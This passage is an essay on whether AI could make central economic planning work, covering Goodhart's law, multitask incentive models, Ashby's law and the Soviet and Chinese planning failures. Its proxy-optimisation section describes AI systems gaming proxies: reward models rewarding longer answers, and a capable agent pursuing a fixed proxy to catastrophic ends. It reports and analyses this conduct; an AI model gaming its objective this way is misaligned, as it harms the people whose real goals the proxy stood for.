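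He then explained why this does not show that planning works. The program assigned 140 firms at random to the 150 sectors, so a typical economy had 61 sectors with no firm, and no new firm could enter. The planner received the true table of which sectors use which inputs. It also received a signal about local conditions, which the program made by averaging hidden regional information, the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought nobody could centralise. The planner recorded no violations of people's rights because the program set that number to zero. The success of any simulated planner means little unless we know what information its designer gave it.

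### Why control might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list three forces that work against centralisation. First, some knowledge may be hard to codify. People still fold laundry and read facial expressions better than machines do, and learning systems do worst in rare situations with little data, such as unusual medical cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people's advantage to shrink. Second, even an economy run entirely by AI might decentralise decisions, because signals take time to travel (a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions) and because machines dealing with one another would keep creating situations that no contract had covered. Third, people may choose to keep decisions local. Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can prevent a company from pooling data, and defendants may want a human judge however well a machine performs.

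They add in passing that local decision-making may do better in times of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. This matters a great deal for correcting errors, because a method that used to work is most likely to stop working at those times.

Goldfarb thinks AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, much of the unwritten skill is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local routines are already in the franchise manual. A restaurant owner with good enough AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain. In the model, AI would then raise α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for two cafés would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. He also points to online platforms such as Shopify, which help coordinate many small sellers without owning them. The café model leaves this out because headquarters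 gets the benefits of coordination only by owning the cafés.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could flow outwards from the centre, but think it will still have the advantage where businesses depend heavily on one another. Access to data may matter a lot, because an independent café can rent the same AI as a chain but doesn't have the chain's sales records from a hundred other cafés.

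### Facts that nobody recorded

Other critics doubt that the knowledge would be there to collect. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. To train a system on such meetings, someone would have to decide what to record. They might keep the transcript, some financial figures and the loan's outcome, but leave out the handshake and the pauses. The system would then reflect that person's judgement about what matters.

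*The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) describes how General Motors' headquarters had arranged to receive local information about inventories and daily cash flows, but discovered in a 1924 downturn that it had no reliable data on how many cars it was selling. Alfred Sloan, the company's president, hurriedly had dealers report their sales and paid an outside firm for figures on new registrations. Davidson takes this to show that planning inside a firm depends on information from outside markets. The episode also shows that a centre can repair a gap in its data, though General Motors found this gap only because of the downturn.

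The objection is likely to weaken as an argument about what machines can perceive. A video of the bank meeting would include the handshake and the pauses, and a learning system could work out for itself which of them predict trouble. Cars now drive themselves, as the essay concedes, although Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. One reader points out, in a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, that predictions of what AI will stay bad at have a poor record over the past ten years.

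Choosing what counts as success is harder to automate because, as the essay puts it, "A reward function can't evaluate its own weights." If the bank trains its system to predict repayment, the system may become extremely good at that. But it won't detect that the bank's refusals are closing shops on the town's high street unless someone has counted the closures and decided that they matter.

### Facts that come from choosing and trying

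Davidson borrows another example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. A person asked out of the blue what she would pay for a can of sparkling water probably has no answer. She finds out after a five-mile walk on a hot day, when a café offers her one for $1.49. On this view her preference exists only once she has to choose, so no survey could have collected it earlier. Davidson allows that an AI can still forecast how many cans the café will sell, but it relies on records of earlier choices to do so.

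Ova turns this into an objection to full planning. An AI planner would learn what people want from records of what they bought when money was limited. If it then abolished prices, it would stop the process that produced those records. He says a way of finding out people's preferences without making them choose within a budget would prove him wrong. His objection is strongest against a planner who abolishes prices altogether. Planners who let people spend a limited income in shops, as Cottrell and Cockshott propose, would keep much of the data about consumers, but would lose the prices that firms pay one another for machines and materials.

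New products raise a similar difficulty. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 even though the rest of the company objected and its surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The Cosmos Institute argues that better data would not have helped, because the product itself partly created the demand. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) draws the same distinction between prediction, which AI does well, and discovery.

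Davidson goes further and says that AI looks only backwards and cannot think outside the box because "the AI is the box". That claim has become harder to defend, because AI models are now solving long-standing problems in mathematics on their own, as the AI company Thinking Machines, which sides with Hayek, observes. Its *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026, argues that mathematics and chess are special because the goal is fixed and no relevant fact is hidden. This distinction describes the limits of AI better than Davidson's claim does. A computer can check a proof by itself, but nobody could check Morita's idea without making some Walkmans and offering them for sale. Somebody will still have to carry out such trials, however intelligent AI becomes.

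A chain could test ten menus in ten cafés each and compare the results more carefully than a hundred separate owners would, so the need for trials doesn't imply that the people running them must be independent of one another. But separate owners can run trials that headquarters would have refused. Morita was senior enough to overrule his colleagues, but most people with ideas that seem unpromising are not. A more capable AI should reject fewer good ideas, but people may also trust its rejections more, which would make the remaining mistakes harder to find.

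### People respond to the plan

If café managers learn that headquarters sets next year's sales quota from this year's sales, some will hold back sales in a good year to keep the quota low. Zou lists truthful reporting and the gaming of metrics among the serious problems for AI planning. The Cosmos Institute argues that there is no fixed economy for a planner to measure, because people change what they do when someone observes them and intervenes. Markets face a version of this problem, since firms and customers adjust to one another, but a market does not depend on one model of everybody's behaviour being right.

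Better AI helps with part of this. Cameras and sensors can check how much flour a café has, so a manager has less room to lie about it, although Zou also counts surveillance as a problem. They are less useful for finding out how hard she could have worked. She will also be able to use AI to work out what headquarters rewards. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a "red queen" race in which machines multiply the situations that other machines must take into account. Because both sides gain from better AI, further progress should not remove this objection.

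Another objection may even get stronger as AI improves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which people make decisions using general knowledge together with facts about their own situation. General knowledge lasts only while people keep making the effort to learn. As AI gives people better advice about their own situations, they have less reason to make that effort, and their shared general knowledge shrinks. If people's effort responds strongly enough to better advice and the advice passes a certain level of accuracy, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though the personal advice remains excellent. According to the Stone Center's plain-language account, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), modestly accurate AI can bring a net benefit while very accurate AI does harm.

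This result is theoretical and depends on people producing the general knowledge. If AI systems come to produce much of it, as they have begun to do in mathematics, the decline need not follow. Knowledge of a neighbourhood's tastes seems more vulnerable to decline. In the café model, that knowledge exists because a manager made the effort to learn it, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentives to invest in their skills.

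### Who controls the information

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that even if an AI could collect and process everything that a market does, whoever controlled it would have too much power. He gave the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. Given that aim, better local knowledge would only have made the grain easier to find.

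Acemoglu also questioned whether private ownership still keeps information dispersed. Google and Microsoft were leading the development of AI when he wrote, and he could easily imagine much of humanity getting its information from the same model. He suggested, contrary to the usual reading of Hayek, that regulation may now be necessary to keep information decentralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share some of this concern. They note that large firms can lobby more effectively, and that a firm gains further political power if it also controls how people search for and summarise news.

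Thinking Machines objects that a few places decide the values of most AI systems, so everyone gets the same character from a given model. It wants organisations to train models on their own knowledge and values, and it sells tools for doing this, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Training models this way could preserve differences that a single standard model would erase, but the company concedes that people who can shape a model can also shape it for harmful ends.

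### The surplus is given

Every result in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model concerns a surplus, V, that the managers and headquarters produce together. One arrangement is better than another if it makes V larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not ask who chose V or whether it is worth having, so their conclusions cover mistakes about how to increase V but not the mistake of pursuing the wrong goal.

A café owner might let pensioners sit all afternoon over one cup of coffee because she likes having them there. If a chain then buys the café, measures V by sales per table, and has an AI that has captured everything the owner knew, headquarters will know the pensioners' names, their habits and exactly how much they cost it. In the model, the sale of the café counts as an improvement. An independent owner might also have to stop letting them stay if rents rose, but a hundred independent owners would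 each decide separately what a café is for.

AI might help to choose better targets. The Cosmos Institute discusses a proposal by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, who observe that markets often pay for proxies such as hours or subscriptions because assessing the actual benefit to each customer would cost too much. They suggest that AI intermediaries could assess that benefit and pay suppliers for it. If this worked, it would correct some errors of goal that markets now leave uncorrected. The Cosmos Institute replies that the intermediary would still need a working definition of benefit, which most people would never inspect, and doubts that users could choose sensibly between rival definitions. But intermediaries with different definitions would sometimes rate the same café differently, and a customer who noticed would have a reason to ask which was wrong.

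## Formal models: how pressure on one measure uses up variety

Most employers and governments cannot observe everything they want, so they reward the part they can measure. The economist Bengt Holmström ran into this problem in his first job, working on a planning model of the 20 to 30 factories owned by the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he recalled factory managers asking which numbers to give him so that headquarters would pay for their projects. He advised the company to abandon the model.

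### Two tasks and one measure

Suppose a teacher has ten units of effort a week. She spends *a* units preparing pupils for a test and *b* units encouraging their curiosity, and the education office can measure only *a*. Suppose the value of her work is *a* × *b*, so neither kind of teaching is any use without the other. An even split gives a value of 25. If rewards push her to spend nine units on the test and one on curiosity, *a* rises from 5 to 9 and the value falls from 25 to 9.

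The same rewards could have helped a teacher who began with one unit on the test and nine on curiosity. Her work would also have had a value of 9, and moving her to an even split would have raised it to 25. Pressure improves her work until *a* reaches 5 and harms it afterwards, but the metric keeps rising, so the office cannot tell from it when to stop.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom worked out what an employer should do in such cases. In their model, a worker divides her attention between tasks, and the more she gives to one, the harder she finds any further work on the other. Up to a point she enjoys working, so she will do some work for a fixed wage. The employer can add a bonus for measured performance.

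One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to her without these. Holmström and Milgrom proved that the best bonus for finishing on time is then zero, however accurately she can measure his speed. On a fixed wage, the builder does not mind how he divides the hours he is willing to work, so he will divide them as the owner asks. Even a tiny bonus would reward him only for speed, so he would spend every hour on that.

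The proof concerns a single builder, but it also implies that the bonus reduces variety among builders. A hundred builders on fixed wages could divide their time in a hundred ways, depending on what each owner wanted, but once they all have the bonus, they all divide it the same way.

Real people rarely respond so completely, because they care about their work and because effort on one task does not always take effort away from another. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach pupils to think, the office should reward test results more strongly. They also found that an employer can do better by giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with a strong bonus, and another worker the rest, with a weaker one. A school could pay a test tutor by results and leave the other teachers on a salary. It would then keep both kinds of teaching without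 having to measure what the salaried teachers do.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The teacher's metric went wrong because her tasks competed for her time. Manheim and Garrabrant define Goodhart effects more generally, as cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants.

In the *regressional* variant, anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose that schools' real quality and the luck in their test results are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out. Schools that score 20 points above the average are then, on average, only 10 points above it in real quality. The office was still right to prefer a school with that score, and it can correct for the luck by halving the gap between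 the school's score and the average.

The *extremal* variant occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among clinics with waits of five to thirty days, those with shorter waits may well be better run, but a clinic with no wait may be one that patients have learned to avoid.

In the *causal* variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a system that scores answers may learn to reward length, which leads to longer answers that are no better.

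In the *adversarial* variant, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which judged branch managers daily on sales. As the sales targets became harder to meet, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

The harm selection does depends partly on how large the errors in the score can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a simple model in which the score is the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, as in the school example, they find only a very weak Goodhart effect. If the errors instead follow a power law, enormous ones are rare but still turn up in a large enough sample. When such errors are more common than equally extreme values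 of the goal, higher scores in the model go with *worse* results among the top scorers.

An office that copies the best third of its schools might do well, while one that searches 20,000 schools for the single highest score may copy a school that cheated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of cases, from those in which more optimisation keeps helping, through those in which it becomes useless, to those in which it does harm. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, and it is usually impossible to tell which family a real metric belongs to, because the extreme errors that matter are rarely seen.

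### A capable agent with a fixed goal

The most pessimistic result comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer gives an AI agent a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, and the agent then learns about the world and picks the course of action that scores best. They compare this agent with one that acts without knowing anything. An untrained robot moving at random falls over and does little harm, while a brilliant robot pursuing an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world into something people would hate. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, so an agent in their model needs competence to cause a catastrophe.

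They prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

For each outcome, there is a chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in, and *p* is the highest of these chances. *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must in effect contain a list of acceptable ones long enough that the agent can reach at least one.

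The size of this limit depends heavily on the assumptions. In the simplest version of their model, if 1% of outcomes are acceptable and the designer wants at least an even chance of getting one, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than a typical phone photo. If *p* is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Specifying a proxy that large would be hopeless, but they offer these figures as an illustration and did not measure them.

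The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are much more orderly, since a person who objects to one famine will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into groups, where the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the limit would often stay just as high. This is the most doubtful part of the argument, because modern AI systems generalise well between very different situations.

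Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that limited capability can make even a poor proxy useful. The agent now maximises λ times its expected score, where λ measures optimisation pressure, minus a penalty for departing from a baseline that spreads its choices evenly over the best uninformed courses of action. If some of the baseline actions are better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and λ does better than the baseline, though the theorem does not show how to find it.

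In this formula, pressure directly reduces the variety of the agent's actions. Its solution gives each baseline action a weight proportional to e^(λ × score). If two actions have scores of 1 and 0, an agent under no pressure (λ = 0) chooses each half the time. When λ is 1, it chooses the higher-scoring action 73% of the time, and when λ is 5, more than 99% of the time. If the proxy gave the worse action the higher score, the agent at λ = 1 would still choose the better one 27% of the time.

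### When does maximising a proxy do harm?

The philosopher Sven Neth asks the same question in *Against Proxy Optimization*, without assuming anything about AI. He starts from a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose the world has several valuable features, resources are limited, and increasing any feature always takes resources. If a proxy leaves out some of the features, then maximising it drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If any were above the minimum, someone could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

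In Neth's example, people value happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) equally, and the possible combinations are those for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best combination has about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If a society starts with 3 of each, its total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, its total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, though it loses all its beauty.

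So the theorem alone does not show that maximising a proxy does harm. Neth rejects the extra condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed, partly because it rules out any scale of value with a lowest point. His replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every possible world where it is at the minimum is worse than today's. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. He thinks it often holds, for example in a university department that counts its publications. The department might accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for the loss of all significance.

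Neth's argument seems right about features that compete for resources, but some valuable features are by-products of others. If shorter waits also make patients less anxious, a clinic frees no resources by making them anxious again, and the theorem does not apply. He also acknowledges that his results concern the long run, so a government could do a lot of good with a proxy before the harm begins.

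He thinks the most practical remedy is to stop optimising once things get worse. He admits that this is difficult, because people would have to know that things were getting worse, and they cannot learn this from the proxy. They would need independent reports, which the third step of the chain removes.

### Copying the best

A population can lose its variety even if nobody changes their behaviour to suit a measure. Suppose half of a city's 100 clinics use a booking method that scores 60 and half use one that scores 40. Each year, clinics adopt each method in proportion to its number of users multiplied by its score. After one year, 60% of clinics use the first method, because its users held 60% of all the points, and the average score has risen from 50 to 52.

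In general, a round of copying raises the average score by the variance of the scores divided by their average. Here every clinic is 10 points from the average of 50, so the variance is 10² = 100 and the average rises by 100/50 = 2 points. (Biologists know a version of this rule as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.) The gain comes from the differences between clinics, which each round of copying reduces. When every clinic scores 60, the variance is zero and copying can no longer raise the average.

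After ten rounds, fewer than two clinics in a hundred still use the weaker method. After *t* rounds, each method's weight is proportional to its score raised to the power *t*, just as it would be for Marklund and colleagues' agent with λ set to *t* and the logarithm of the score as its measure. Mild selection over a long period can therefore remove as much variety as severe selection over a short one.

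Suppose conditions change and the method that scored 60 now scores 20, while the other still scores 40. If a single clinic still uses the method that scores 40, copying will bring it back to a majority of clinics in seven rounds. If none does, the city stays at 20 until someone reinvents that method or finds its description in a file.

Keeping that one clinic lowers the average only from 60 to 59.8, but the city would have to know which abandoned method it was going to need. Keeping one clinic on each of fifty abandoned methods, all scoring 40, would bring the average back down to 50. This is the strongest argument for letting most alternatives go, and it means the value of variety depends on how often conditions change and how hard it is to revive a lost practice.

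Clinics with equal scores can also use different methods. If ten methods all score 60, copying can't raise the score now, but keeping all ten gives the clinics more chances that one will still work after conditions change. Proportional copying gives them no reason to abandon any of the methods. A method is more likely to disappear by chance, or because a manager decides that using only one would be tidier.

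The organisational theorist James March studied a related problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He used "exploitation" for refining and using what an organisation already knows, and "exploration" for searching and experimenting. Exploitation usually brings quicker and more certain rewards, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to drift towards it, even if this harms the organisation later. Bandit models represent the same trade-off for a single learner.

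March also simulated an organisation whose members hold beliefs about an outside reality. The members gradually adopt the organisation's official beliefs, while the official beliefs shift towards those of members who know better. The organisation ended up knowing more when its members adopted the official beliefs slowly. When they adopted them quickly, they all agreed before the organisation could learn what the dissenters knew. When reality kept changing, moderate staff turnover also helped, because newcomers differed from the official view, even though they knew less on average than the people they replaced. Too much turnover was harmful because people left before anyone could learn from them. March's organisation could improve only because its official beliefs moved towards those of members who were closer to the truth, and a real organisation may not know who those members are.

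### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, approached variety from another direction. His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator, which is anything that tries to keep some quantity steady while disturbances push it about. If there are *D* possible disturbances and the regulator has *R* possible responses, the number of different outcomes, *O*, cannot be smaller than

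*O* ≥ *D* / *R*

Suppose that without cooling, a greenhouse would be 0 to 7 degrees too warm, in whole degrees, each equally often. The gardener can either do nothing or cool it by 4 degrees. If she cools it only on the four warmest kinds of day, it is always 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm. With two responses to eight disturbances, she cannot reduce the number of outcomes below four. With eight cooling settings, one for each disturbance, she could keep the temperature constant. Measured in bits, the disturbances contain 3 bits of variety, her two responses remove 1, and 2 remain.

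*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) points out that the law is a mathematical theorem rather than a law of nature, so it holds only when its assumptions do. One assumption is that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. Disturbances that one response can handle therefore count as one. If one vaccine works against eight strains of a virus, a health service needs only one response to them.

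Buffers can also reduce the variety a regulator has to handle. Thick walls might cut the eight greenhouse conditions to four before the gardener acts, and her two responses would then leave only two outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the popular claim that a regulator must always have at least as much variety as its environment, because that claim ignores buffering. A bacterium can only change how often it moves at random, yet it copes with a complicated environment because these movements usually take it somewhere better.

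The regulator must also know which response fits which disturbance. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) extends the law by subtracting this ignorance from the regulator's variety. If the gardener chose between her two settings by tossing a coin, she would gain nothing from having two, and at least 3 bits of variety would remain.

A single metric can do damage even if every practice survives, because it limits what a regulator can learn. According to *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013), Ashby also concluded that a regulator can control no more than it can receive as a channel of communication. Ashby (1991), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a reprint of a 1958 paper, connects the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. A gardener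 with eight settings who hears only "too hot" or "fine" can do no better than one with two settings. A health office that learns only whether each clinic met its target can distinguish only two situations at each clinic, however many remedies it has.

Uniformity may be the better choice when a disturbance is large. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) criticises Ashby's law for ignoring scale, and argues that large changes in the environment call for large-scale responses. For example, a hundred towns may need a single shared dam even if their individual flood plans provide plenty of variety.

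In *Design for Dynamic Fitness*, Garcia, Deslatte and colleagues (2026) used Ashby's law to compare 16 American urban water utilities over 35 years. They concluded that institutions that can cope with more complex conditions invest in both information processing and a range of responses. The cases don't all fit this conclusion neatly. In San Jose, where state regulation constrains the utility, only the state government responded to the 2007–09 drought. San Antonio's utility had similar constraints but responded promptly and effectively in 2011, perhaps because a long dispute over its aquifer had already produced a comprehensive planning process. Garcia and colleagues also describe fully centralised systems as exploiting information more than exploring, which limits their ability to correct errors when conditions change. None of the 16 utilities was fully centralised, so the researchers assumed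 this rather than tested it.

### Where the models join, and where they don't

These models might be combined into one argument, in which rewards move effort to the measured task and copying then spreads whichever practice scores best until no others are left. Ashby's law would then imply that a system with so few responses cannot contain an unfamiliar disturbance.

The last of these steps is weak, because Ashby's variety is the range of responses available to one regulator, while copying removes variety across a population. Suppose eight clinics each have a single rigid procedure, different from the others. The population has eight procedures, but a patient who arrives at the wrong clinic gets no benefit from the other seven. If all eight clinics instead used the same handbook, with eight procedures and an explanation of when to use each, there would be no variety between clinics, yet every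 clinic would be well prepared for the eight problems in the handbook.

Differences between clinics become a set of responses only if someone can see what has gone wrong, find the clinic that handles it well, and send patients there or copy its procedure elsewhere. That takes feedback, time and authority. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) notes that the management theorist Stafford Beer applied Ashby's law to organisations, but the law does not show that an organisation can draw on its members' differences in this way. Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem on diverse problem-solvers comes closer to showing this, because it is about groups. The handbook covers only problems its writers foresaw, so a population of different clinics may still do better against a ninth problem.

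In the teacher's case, "variety" has yet another meaning, the mix of tasks in one person's week. A school could lose that mix even if its teachers still prepared pupils for the test in many different ways.

The models also deal with different kinds of error. The copying and greenhouse models are about errors of method, because they take the score or the desired temperature as given. For example, a gardener with eight settings can hold the greenhouse at exactly the desired temperature even if that temperature kills the plants. Only the proxy models include a separate true value, which the modeller specifies. They can show how a target diverges from what people value, but not how people would discover that their values were mistaken.

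### Would several metrics help?

When one measure leaves things out, adding another can help. According to Holmström's work, an extra measure is worth using only if it adds information about what the worker did. Even a very noisy measure can meet this condition, but a second test whose scores rise and fall exactly with those of the first adds nothing, however accurate it is.

How an employer combines the measures matters just as much. Suppose the education office finds a way to measure curiosity and pays the teacher by an index that gives *a* and *b* equal weight. Every split of her ten units now earns the same, so she has no financial reason to avoid an even split. But if the office gives the test 51% of the weight, she earns most by spending all ten units on it. An index that multiplied the two numbers would lead her to the even split, but the office could choose that formula only if it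 already knew how the two kinds of teaching combine to produce value.

A weighted index is still one number, and copying by an index removes variety just as copying by a single measure does. Separate judges who each act on their own measure can have a different effect. Suppose clinics use three methods with these invented scores:

| Method | Waiting time | Patients' ratings | Equal-weight index |
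|---|---|---|---|
| Short appointments | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Long appointments | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Mixed | 52 | 52 | 52 |

If one office copies the methods that score highest on the index, every clinic eventually uses the mixed method. If two funders each run half the clinics, and one copies the methods with the shortest waits while the other copies those patients rate highest, short appointments take over the first half and long appointments the second. The city then scores 50 on the index instead of 52, but anyone who compares the two halves can see what each measure leaves out. This variety lasts because each funder can keep a method going without the other's consent. If both funders had to approve every clinic, and each required a score of at least 50, only the mixed method would pass and the variety would disappear again.

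*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader case for this remedy. It responds to an article in which Yohan John and colleagues called proxy failure an inherent risk in any goal-oriented system. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that hunger, thirst and the desire to mate are each imperfect proxies for evolutionary success, and work better in balance than when one takes over, as in addiction. They also describe programs that evolve by playing rock-paper-scissors against one another. If all of them settle on rock, a mutant that plays paper takes over, then one that plays scissors, and the population can keep cycling through the three moves without improving. In a diverse population, programs have to find strategies that work against many opponents.

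Kurth-Nelson and colleagues recommend AI systems with different objectives, and periods of separation so that different approaches can develop before they meet. Their short commentary shows that the idea fits many examples, but it doesn't establish how much diversity is enough. The example of the brain may also make the remedy look more effective than it would be for a government. Natural selection adjusted the brain's drives over hundreds of millions of years against the outcome they stand in for, while six indicators chosen by a government would not have been adjusted in this way.

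Neth warns that when several proxies are used, all of them may omit the same thing, especially if it is hard to measure. Separate judges have this weakness too. If each of two judges misses a fault 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But if both rely on the same records and those records omit the fault, both will miss it every time.

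## Historical cases: output plans, famine, forests and eradication

In 1959 China's leaders judged the harvest by figures from provincial officials whose careers depended on good news, and they exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain while peasants starved. That famine is the clearest example of the four-step chain. Soviet industry and German forestry fit it less well. China's later reformers and the doctors who eradicated smallpox seem to count against it, because each group had one dominant goal and still changed its methods. The cases differ in what variety people gave up, whose reports stopped reaching those in charge, and how long it took to correct the error.

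### Soviet factories and the giant nail

From the late 1920s Soviet planners gave each factory an annual output plan in tonnes, metres or roubles. A manager who fulfilled the plan earned a large bonus, while one who reached 99% usually earned none. The economist Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) draws on interviews with emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry to describe how managers coped.

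Managers learned not to exceed their targets by much, because planners usually set next year's target a little above this year's output. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes of pipe, its target is 100, and planners add 3% to whatever it makes. If the manager makes 120 tonnes, he gets one bonus and then faces a target of about 124, which he can't reach. If he makes 102, his next target is about 105, he gets the bonus again, and the planners never find out that the factory can make 120.

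Managers also requested more materials and workers than they needed, because they could not rely on deliveries. The Hungarian economist János Kornai argued in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) that hoarding led to more hoarding, because it made supplies less reliable for everyone else. High prices did little to restrain a manager who expected the state to cover his losses. So the planners had poor figures for both what factories could make and what they needed.

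Soviet factories distorted their products to meet output targets. Alec Nove wrote in *The Soviet Economic System* (1977) that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick because planners counted it by weight. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained publicly that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible. Many writers illustrate the problem with a nail factory that made tiny nails when planners set its target by number, and one gigantic nail when they set it by weight. The giant nail comes from a cartoon of around 1960 in *Krokodil*, a satirical magazine, and nobody seems to have documented a factory that made one.

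The leadership knew about the fault, complained about it and let *Krokodil*, an official publication, make fun of it, but had no alternative to switch to. The government had closed most private industry and trade by the early 1930s, so a builder who wanted thinner steel had no other supplier. In 1965 reformers replaced gross output with sales and profit as the main indicators, and in 1979 they tried a measure of net output. Managers adapted to each new indicator, and planners kept the same basic method for about sixty years, until the Soviet Union collapsed.

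Some variety survived unofficially. Berliner described "pushers", whom factories employed to obtain missing supplies through favours and barter. They broke the plan's rules to keep it working, and their success probably made the plan look better than it was.

The Soviet system also did some things well. Qian, Roland and Xu (2005), in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, compare its steel industry with China's. Soviet output rose from 14.5 million tonnes in 1947 to 102 million in 1967. China started from a similar level, 13.3 million tonnes in 1969, and reached only 61.6 million twenty years later. They credit the Soviet practice of giving each ministry one specialised branch of industry, which suits a standard product that engineers already know how to make. Part of the early Soviet growth was recovery from the war. Measuring output in tonnes also encouraged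 thick sheets, but that can't explain a sevenfold increase.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from 16.5 million to 45 million. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how the government had by then banned private grain stores and markets, moved cooking into communal kitchens, and stopped peasants from leaving their villages. Stored grain, private markets, home cooking and the freedom to leave had each given families a way to survive a bad harvest. Without them, only the state could feed a village that ran out of food.

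Every autumn the state required each locality to deliver grain, a system called procurement, and officials competed to report implausibly high yields. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in a preliminary draft titled *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, trace this competition to a commune in Henan that claimed in June 1958 to have grown 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, some sixty times what Chinese farmers average today. All 22 provinces in their data exaggerated the 1958 harvest, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

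The leaders in Beijing knew that officials exaggerated the harvest, and they tried to allow for it. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture cut the reported total and gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tonnes of grain, with a guaranteed minimum of 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million tonnes. Unlike Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician, the vice-premier did not know enough about the people sending him figures to correct for their exaggeration. Thinking they had too much grain, the leaders reduced the area sown by about a tenth in 1959.

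Fan and colleagues also describe how other sources of information disappeared. With markets closed, grain prices could not rise to reveal a shortage. The press celebrated records, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The national statistics bureau had no local offices. Its director advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them later. As a result, nobody sent the accurate reports that existed. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false figures in the summer of 1959, Mao purged him.

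#### How much did the targets contribute?

Meng and colleagues ask why millions starved even though the countryside as a whole still had about 2,329 calories per person per day after procurement in 1959. They think people needed only 1,871 for heavy labour and children's healthy growth. Death rates were also higher in the provinces that produced *more* grain per person, a pattern they find only in the famine years.

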